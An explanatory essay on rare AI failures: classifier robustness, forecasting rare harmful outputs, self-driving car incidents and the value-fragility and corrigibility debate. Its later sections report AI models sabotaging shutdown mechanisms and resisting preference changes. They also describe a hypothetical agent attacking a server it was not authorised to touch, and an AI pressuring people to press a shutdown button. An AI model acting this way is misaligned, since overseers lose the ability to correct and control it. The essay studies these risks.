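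If no kind of case becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the limit rises to at most 3k/n. But k has no upper bound for a kind of case that the test source never produced. k can also be very large when someone searches for missed cases, because a search may find in an hour a case that random testing would not find in years.

Updating the system causes a similar problem. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests goes back to zero with each new version, because the earlier tests were of a different system. Makers who want to keep counting the earlier tests need some other reason to believe that the update didn't create new failures.

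### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research tried to build a filter that would almost never fail. Their system took three sentences from a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce any physical injury. One language model proposed sentences, and another, the classifier, estimated the probability that each contained an injury. The classifier failed when it let an injury through. They chose this harmless task because ordinary people can easily recognise a failure.

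The first classifier learned from 166,210 snippets of fan fiction, each consisting of a prompt and a continuation. Contractors had labelled about 10% of them as injurious. The researchers then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each adding snippets that an earlier classifier had wrongly accepted, along with harmless ones that contractors had labelled in the process:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand, which added 1,492 training examples.
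- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the successful ones, which added 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

They removed an equal number of the original snippets each time, so that every classifier trained on the same amount of data.

The researchers set the finished filter to the strictest threshold that didn't noticeably make the stories worse. It rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. Readers who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The threshold could be this strict because the story generator could always propose another sentence. A medical detector can't swap one case for another, since it has to assess the patient it is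 given.

In a new set of 100,033 snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifiers missed two or three of them. Their coverage was therefore about 99.9%, but they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. With two misses, the 95% upper limit on the true miss rate is 0.26%, three times the observed rate. About one in 37,000 of the snippets that the final classifier accepted contained an injury. At that error rate, a service that produced a billion sentences a day would let through about 27,000 injuries a day.

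The original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to ordinary errors, but this test could hardly have detected a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the miss rate had halved, the test would need roughly 58,000 injurious snippets for each classifier, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. At the test set's frequency of injuries, that means labelling about 2.4 million snippets.

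Adversarial training did make missed cases harder to find on purpose. With the rewriting tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also caught more of the snippets that had fooled its predecessors. Most of the snippets that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, which suggests that its remaining gaps were old ones that training had not closed.

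The contractors' later successes tended to be milder. The worst in a small sample against the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found snippets with direct injuries. One snippet, found after the study in about 40 minutes, made a character's death completely explicit, yet the classifier gave the snippet a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

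The team later judged that the project fell well short of its aim. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' rewrites, which would make it look more robust than it was. A filter that misses one injury in a thousand in ordinary use can therefore still fail within an hour when a person with a good tool attacks it.

### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't found

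The rule of three uses only the fact that each test passed. A language model can provide more information, because it chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same request differently each time. Two requests may both get a safe answer in testing even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful answer and the other a 1 in 100 million chance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Their team, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, used it to predict failures in a much larger set of requests than they had tested. They estimate the probability for each test request, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate to the still higher ones that a larger set would contain. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. They expect it to follow

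−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are positive numbers fitted to the ten values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this pattern. In the following invented example, k is about 0.3, so the number of zeros in the odds halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Requests | Highest elicitation probability expected |
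|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly see no failures, but could still infer from the trend in the probabilities that a million requests would probably include one that often causes a failure.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the sample had 900 requests and the set had 90,000.

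The average forecast was off by a factor of about 50, so those outside the factor of ten must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test requests rather than using only the highest ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

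Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted that some request would work more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, although a model's choices there may not match what it would do in a real task.

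Jones and colleagues found that small probabilities can add up to a high total risk over many requests, even if no single request is likely to succeed. A developer who looks only for requests that reliably work may therefore overlook most of the danger.

These forecasts avoid the limit set by the rule of three by assuming that the worst requests follow the same trend as the ones already tested. A separate kind of failure may not follow that trend. Suppose one request in ten million contains an unusual phrase that always produces a harmful answer. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the phrase, and testing the other requests would not reveal the problem. At a billion requests a day, the phrase would appear about 100 times a day.

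The largest sets in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the samples, and the sets and samples came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the requests change, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest that developers continue forecasting after release, when they can see the requests people actually send.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

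A gap that the makers already know about doesn't require millions of tests. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

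The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It gave each object a likely goal based on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane, and that an unknown object, labeled "other", would stay where it was. Each time an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, which in her case were the evidence that she was walking across the road.

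| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other by turns | along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

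Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop. It was still nearly 50 metres away when the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, so a correct prediction even then could have prevented the crash. By the time the software recognised the emergency, the car was too close to stop in time.

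The software then waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently for no reason, but it also slowed the response to real hazards. After the delay, the software still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the impact.

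The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road; she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object is reclassified.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken but the design can't handle a situation. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Manufacturers have to shrink both unsafe groups. They can deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the design or by keeping the vehicle away from places where it occurs. To find the unknown ones, they have to search for them or drive until they turn up.

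The makers could have listed the Tempe scenario before any driving, because people often cross roads away from crosswalks. For the unknown unsafe group, the rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate. If the car drives n miles without a failure, the combined rate of all failures in that group is probably below 3/n per mile, provided that the car and the roads stay the same. Those miles don't show which scenarios are in the group.

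### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. That September, one of them stopped for a school bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before the update. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car then drove on to clear the road.

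If Waymo's account is right, this failure never occurred in the first 100 million miles, so the rule of three would have put its rate at no more than about one in 33 million miles. That was good evidence about the old software, but police then issued 12 citations for the failure between late September and mid-November. At about two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles, over 25 times the earlier limit. The true rate was probably higher, since many violations go unreported.

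Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software for 3,067 vehicles in December. It reported no collisions from the fault. But the violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported a 20th citation in Austin, Texas, by 1 December. By late January the count there was 23, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further incident in Austin on 25 March.

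NHTSA later opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The rule of three can give a rough estimate of how much evidence this period without citations provides. Only encounters with stopped school buses count as tests, and these are rare during the summer holidays, so most of the miles driven don't count.

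Waymo's chief safety officer told a local news station that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If that means 3,000 a week, ten school weeks without a violation would put an upper bound of one in 10,000 encounters on the failure rate. A rate that high would still allow about two violations in a typical seven-week half-term.

Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations of this law in the same school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority. We can't tell from these counts which group was safer without knowing how often each met a stopped bus. A software fault, unlike one driver's carelessness, is in every car in the fleet, so many cars can make the same mistake on the same day.

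Other unsafe scenarios have emerged during use. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In June 2026 the company recalled software over its behaviour around construction zones. NHTSA records that Waymo had first restricted driving on freeways until engineers could find the causes. Waymo was applying the narrow-boundary approach after the fact, giving up some safe journeys to avoid a kind of case it now knew its cars handled badly.

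### Does a second detector help?

Makers who can't get one detector to miss few enough cases may add another. The chance that both miss a case is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

If two detectors each miss 5% of dangerous cases and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of those cases get past both. If they miss the same cases, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and 5% still get past both. The table shows how this joint miss rate grows with the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together.

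| Correlation | Cases that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even detectors that have nothing in common tend to fail together if some cases are harder than others. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of easy cases and 9% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Each then misses 5% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both miss (0.01² + 0.09²)/2, or 0.41%, of cases, which is more than the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall rates. In general, the joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across cases.

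Detectors are more likely to have different gaps if they rely on different information. Two probes on the same layer of a network may both miss any case that the network doesn't represent, while a separate filter that works directly on the text might catch it. Extra detectors raise more false alarms, though. The injury classifier wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless sentences. If a system used two filters with that error rate and rejected anything either one flagged, it could reject up to half of all harmless sentences.

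The driving cases show how layers of protection can fail together. Uber's car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had these switched off while its own software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection, leaving only the human operator as a backup. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. A human backup may therefore become less reliable when the first layer seems more reliable.

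In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had been right to stop and to ask for help, but the assistant's wrong answer overrode its correct decision. Whether a second opinion makes a system safer depends partly on how the two judgments are combined. If both had needed to agree before the car could move, and the car had continued to treat the bus as a reason to stop, the wrong answer would have done no harm.

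Makers can't establish a low joint miss rate by testing each detector separately. Sixty clean tests on dangerous cases would show that a detector misses no more than about 5%, but two such results don't show whether the detectors miss the same cases. Testers can check this by trying the second detector on cases the first misses. If the first misses 5%, they need about 1,200 dangerous cases to collect 60 misses, and the second has to catch all 60 to support a joint rate of 0.25%. By the rule of three, testing the two detectors together would also take 1,200 cases to support that rate.

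## Must an AI system capture human values completely?

Developers can tolerate a rare failure if they know roughly how much harm it could do. An old argument about AI holds that this harm has no useful limit when a powerful enough system is pursuing human values. On this view, a learned version of human values has to be nearly complete, because leaving out one important part could destroy almost everything people care about.

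### The argument from fragility

The argument has four premises:

1. Human values have many parts, and no short description captures them all.
2. Any goal that people write for an AI system, or train into it, will omit or distort some part.
3. A powerful optimiser pushes whatever its goal omits to an extreme.
4. For at least some parts, losing that one part makes the outcome almost worthless.

Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI system would need a lot of information in its goal to act rightly without learning anything more from people. A system that keeps consulting people could start with less.

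Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* defends the last premise by imagining minds that have nearly all human values. One mind lacks boredom, so it repeats a single excellent experience forever. Another wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't mind whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would be.

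Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. People want novelty for its own sake, but an efficient optimiser tries new things only while it can expect to learn something useful. Given 1,000 dinners, it might try 40 restaurants and then eat at the best one for the other 960.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the premise about extremes in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Russell's point, which resembles the theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is that a system will often set the variables missing from its goal to extreme values. The simplest case is a linear goal with a convex, flat-sided region of options, where a best option always lies at a corner. Suppose a farmer has 100 hectares, and each hectare earns £300 as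 wheat, £290 as barley and nothing as meadow. A program that maximises profit will plant all 100 with wheat. It grows no barley, although barley earns nearly as much, and leaves no meadow for the farmer's children to play in.

The last premise depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose an outcome has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1, and a system raises nine of them to 1 while the tenth falls to 0. The outcome's value is 0.9 if it is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Boredom and consciousness are persuasive examples because they seem to multiply the value of the other parts. For instance, a million copies of one experience may be worth little more than a single copy. Yudkowsky's examples don't show how many parts of human value work this way.

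### Fragile to which changes?

In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace doubts that a learned goal would omit whole parts of human value. The usual examples of such omissions come from people trying to define value by hand, and she expects a trained system to make smaller errors, like those image generators make with faces. She suggests that even a handwritten definition might come fairly close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years. She accepts that neither method would capture human values exactly.

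Grace has a larger doubt about the assumption that an AI system takes over the world suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying and replacing them. The outcome then depends on whether corrections keep pace with the systems' growing influence. She points out that corporations and political processes already pull the world away from broad human values, while law and social pressure pull it back.

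To see how much the pace matters, suppose AI systems make 1% of the world's important decisions, and that this share doubles every year, reaching 64% after six years. Suppose also that 20% of their decisions go against what people want at the start, which is 0.2% of all important decisions.

| Share of remaining error removed each year | AI decisions that go wrong after six years | Share of all important decisions that AI gets wrong |
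|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| One third | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| One half | 0.3% | 0.2% |

If people halve the error every year, AI systems do no more damage after six years than at the start, despite having 64 times the influence. The calculation assumes that the systems don't resist correction, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute.

A reviewer of Grace's post argued that the debate had not fully specified the question. Fragility is how sensitive an outcome is to a change, so whether value is fragile depends on what changes and what happens afterwards. Changing the examples a system learns from is different from changing the goal of a finished maximiser. The same flawed goal would do less damage in a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options, than in a system that always picks the top one. Someone who expects a single maximiser to take over may therefore call value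 fragile, while someone who expects many limited systems under human control may not, even if they agree about what people value.

Another commenter suggested a way to make this precise. Near the best possible outcome, the value lost by moving away from it is about

½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where each d is how far the world moves in one direction and each λ is how sharply value falls in that direction. If λ₁ is 200 and λ₂ is 0.02, a move of 0.1 costs 1 in the first direction and only 0.0001 in the second. A flawed goal does little harm if the system can move the world only in directions with a small λ. But the formula holds only near the best outcome, and the fragility argument is about systems that may move the world a long way from it.

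### Familiar concepts and unfamiliar cases

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects natural abstraction to work, meaning that a powerful AI system's concepts would be close enough to human ones for us to translate between them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this belief. If natural abstraction fails badly, he argues, the system can't represent what an instruction means, and a 99% chance of disaster would be a reasonable estimate. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about natural abstraction.

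In a reply under the post, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky accepts that an AI system may well share concepts that describe the outside world, such as "electron". The commenter is less hopeful about concepts that depend on the mind using them, which include human values and the willingness to accept correction. For example, people call something easy to understand when it takes them little effort, but an AI system may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them.

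Even if a system shares our concepts, it may apply them differently in unusual cases, but people also disagree with each other about such cases. One reader of Wentworth's post gives the example of a couple who have had both a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce. A priest may say that they were never married, while a neighbour says that they were. Because the boundaries of human concepts like "marriage" are imprecise, nobody can demand that a system match them exactly, and a system that disagrees with us only at those boundaries has not clearly missed any part of the concept.

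This answer covers cases that people have thought about and disagree on, but not cases that no one has imagined. One researcher proposed that AI systems could learn values by learning the concepts people use. A critic objected that a system might well learn that familiar kinds of suffering are bad, but would have a lot of freedom in how to classify something possible only with molecular machines, or a method of persuasion that human brains can't grasp. The search for the best action might also lead a system to such cases. Someone replied that people do have views about how to settle hard questions, for instance that longer thought is usually better than shorter thought. A system could learn these views and use them where people have no opinion about the case itself.

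### Rejecting actions instead of choosing a future

Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the fragility argument. In a 2025 essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he agrees that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would create a world people would find roughly worthless. He also agrees that current training methods probably can't get such goals exactly right, but he thinks developers should build a different kind of system.

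Yudkowsky uses the word "sovereign" for an AI system with values good enough that people could let it shape the future without being able to correct it. Carlsmith points out that, by the usual arguments, even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, because control would help it achieve its goals. He prefers systems that follow instructions and reject "rogue" options, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown. Researchers often call a system that accepts correction "corrigible".

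Such a system needs motives that apply to actions more than to long-term outcomes. An agent with a rule against lying rejects any action that involves a lie, even if lying now would keep it from telling five lies later. It also doesn't search for the most honest action possible. It uses other considerations to choose among the actions that don't involve lying.

The learned concept therefore serves as a detector of forbidden actions instead of a target. Carlsmith compares these two uses to recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph and making the most catlike image possible. He expects recognition to need a less exact concept, because nothing is searching for the image that scores highest. Image classifiers often work well enough on new photographs to be useful, even though adversarial examples can fool them.

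He imagines two AI systems, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps a system safe, schmonesty will too, as long as the two concepts match in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. People's concepts differ in the same way. Bob and Sally might disagree about honesty in bizarre hypothetical cases, yet both could be trustworthy.

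Carlsmith concludes that odd motives imply odd behaviour on some inputs, but not necessarily disaster. Disaster requires a system to seek power on inputs that give it a real chance of succeeding. He thinks the book doesn't do enough to connect odd behaviour to disaster. To connect them, it would have to show that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that a slightly different set of decision rules, with identical behaviour in training and testing, would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking in real use.

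He also denies that any desire for power is enough to make a system try to take over. The decision depends on how much it wants the power, how satisfied it is with the permitted options, how strongly it objects to the rogue action itself, and how much it fears failure. In a simplified version, let A be the gain from success compared with the best permitted option, F the loss from failure, I the system's aversion to the action, and p the chance of success. The system goes rogue when

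pA − (1 − p)F − I > 0

Suppose A is 10 and F is 50. With no aversion to the action (I = 0), the system would act only if its chance of success, p, were above 83%. With I = 5, p would have to be above 92%, and with I above 10, the system would never act. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by strengthening the aversion or by restricting the system's options to lower p. Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky and Soares as assuming that a superintelligence could take over so easily that fear of failure would hardly matter.

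He places his hopes mainly in AI systems of intermediate capability, whose options people can still restrict. He thinks that if these systems followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, they could do a great deal of research on making later systems safe. A few copies might misbehave on strange inputs, but people could use the other copies to help deal with the ones that do.

### The difficulties he concedes

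Carlsmith wants some AI systems to pursue long-term results when people ask them to, which creates a conflict between the goal and the limits people set on it. A system told to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law could make more if it found a way around the instruction to obey the law.

Carlsmith regards the "nearest unblocked neighbour" as one of the two biggest problems. If developers block one harmful route to a goal, the system may find a similar route that the rule doesn't cover. For example, a system that never lies might find a way to take power without saying anything false. The risk grows with the number of options, as it does when choosing the best of many plans. A filter that independently blocks each harmful route 99% of the time has a 95% chance of blocking all of five routes, but almost no chance of blocking all of 1,000. Carlsmith says the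 argument would apply even to a system with ideal human scruples if it had enough ways to take over.

The other big problem is how much weight to give a rule. If the weight is too low, the system may break the rule in an important case because other goals outweigh it. If it is too high, the system may avoid so many actions that could break the rule that it is no longer useful. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea, so developers would have to find a weight in between.

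Rules can also fail when a system's understanding changes. If its concept of lying depends on one way of describing the world, the concept may not apply properly once the system adopts another. A system may also behave well in tests to mislead the testers, a danger Carlsmith takes very seriously. These failures are harder to predict when the system's motives are unfamiliar. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have motives strange to us, and says that if developers have to do so at first, they should move to better methods quickly.

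One reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that trained-in rules may be shallower than Carlsmith expects. The system's planning would still aim at completing the task, and the rules would only constrain it from outside. An operator who might say "stop" would then be an obstacle to the system's goal. The reader would prefer to train the planning itself towards keeping the operator in control, so that following instructions would serve that goal instead of limiting it.

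### Yudkowsky and Soares's answer

Yudkowsky and Soares don't find it reassuring that today's systems misbehave mostly in extreme cases. They argue that a superintelligence would constantly face such cases, because it would have options that no person or AI system has had before. Most of the food in a modern shop would have been extreme to our distant ancestors, and the taste for sugar and fat that served them well now leads people to ice cream. If this is right, Carlsmith's dangerous inputs would lie far from the training data, where honesty and schmonesty are most likely to differ.

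The material reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also argues that corrigibility conflicts with intelligence itself. It says that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that a safeguard is an obstacle when it restricts how a system pursues its goal. The skill that makes a system useful would therefore help it get past the limits its makers set.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a shutdown button. A system should pursue one goal, U1, which is to follow instructions, until someone presses the button, and then switch to another, U2, which is to shut down cleanly. If it expects a score of 10 when nobody presses the button and 5 when somebody does, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. The designers could rescale U2 so that both scores are 10, which removes that reason for now. But if a setback lowers the expected score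 under U1 to 6, the system gains 4 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Participants in workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, looked for a design without such incentives and found no good one.

Carlsmith thinks this research focused too much on agents that maximise one consistent score over time. He expects corrigibility to look more like a rule such as "don't resist shutdown now", which doesn't fit that description. Some readers of the reproduced material also object that maximising a score is a poor description of people, companies or language models. Others say it is still the best theory available for rational agents.

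The two sides also disagree about testing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI system to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to learn how he would rule a country. Other people in the town can still stop him, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Carlsmith agrees that moving from safe to dangerous situations is risky, but doubts that the change has to be large. Developers could increase a system's abilities only where it has no chance to go rogue, then train and test it at that level of ability before giving it more freedom.

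### Having a concept and being moved by it

A system can know what people mean by "honest" and still lie. The earlier evidence from probes doesn't show that a system will act on what it has learned, since a probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Grace's comparison with generated faces doesn't show this either, since it is about whether a system could learn what people value.

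Carlsmith believes that training is more likely to turn a concept into a motive if the system already has that concept, though having it doesn't guarantee this. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to be assistants, so they have concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on. Evolution couldn't directly give early humans the motive of "having as many descendants as possible", because they had no such concept.

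Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a similar argument in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*. In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, training language models to write flawed code also made them behave badly in other ways, including declaring themselves Nazis. This suggests that the models represent good behaviour as a fairly unified concept, so training them to be good in one respect might make them good in others. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a small piece of good news for weaker systems, but they doubt that the models' concept of goodness would lead to good outcomes if a superintelligence pursued it. The concept might, for example, give too much weight to what most people approve of. They mention that Llama 2 once refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical.

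Yudkowsky and Soares also object that even if a system had a perfect concept of human values, nobody knows how to train it to pursue that particular concept reliably. ChatGPT, for example, has said that people shouldn't encourage someone with psychosis in their delusions, and has then done so itself. In what appears to be his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky likewise suggests that they may disagree more about this than about whether the concepts match. Wentworth appears to have answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim a system reliably either, and that his hopes rest on other methods.

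Adding examples can fill gaps in what a system represents, but it may not stop the system from taking an action it already recognises as forbidden. That possibility weakens the case for treating complete coverage as the main requirement for safety.

### When a system exceeds its authority

When an agent (here, an AI system that carries out long tasks with tools) goes beyond what people have authorised, its behaviour alone doesn't tell us whether it lacks a good concept of authorisation or disregards the one it has. Suppose an agent has permission to test a company's server but attacks a supplier's server too. At least three explanations are possible, and each calls for a different remedy:

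| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's concept of "authorised" wrongly includes suppliers | Asked about the same action in a neutral setting, it says the action is allowed | More varied training examples |
| The agent has the facts wrong and thinks the supplier's server is part of the exercise | It stops once it learns who owns the server | Clearer information about its surroundings |
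| The agent recognises that the action is unauthorised and does it anyway | It says the action is forbidden, both in a neutral setting and during the task | Different rewards in training, or fewer options |

These tests aren't conclusive, because a model may answer correctly when asked directly about authorisation but not use the concept while working on a task. Researchers could look for the concept in the model's activations during the task, then strengthen or weaken it to see whether the model's choices change.

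A dispute about shutdown shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that language models sometimes sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. In the discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's material, one reader cites an investigation in which the researcher Neel Nanda found that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. A Palisade employee replies that confusion can't be the whole explanation, because some models still sabotaged the mechanism after explicit instructions about priority.

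Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. They say people who had studied the problem predicted such behaviour long before. The reader who cites Nanda answers that intelligence alone doesn't explain it, because according to a follow-up study, a model of about the same ability may not behave this way.

Carlsmith can fairly point out that such results can be explained without a strange long-term goal. By his account, models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so to finish a task or pursue a recognisable goal, such as being helpful. But a model that sabotages its own shutdown despite explicit instructions does not yet have the reliable aversion to forbidden actions that his proposal requires.

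The shutdown results fit Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that skilled problem-solvers will find ways around safeguards. The results don't show that a small error in a system's values would lead to the loss of everything people value. The experiments tested whether models accept limits and correction, and they provide little evidence about how complete the models' values are.
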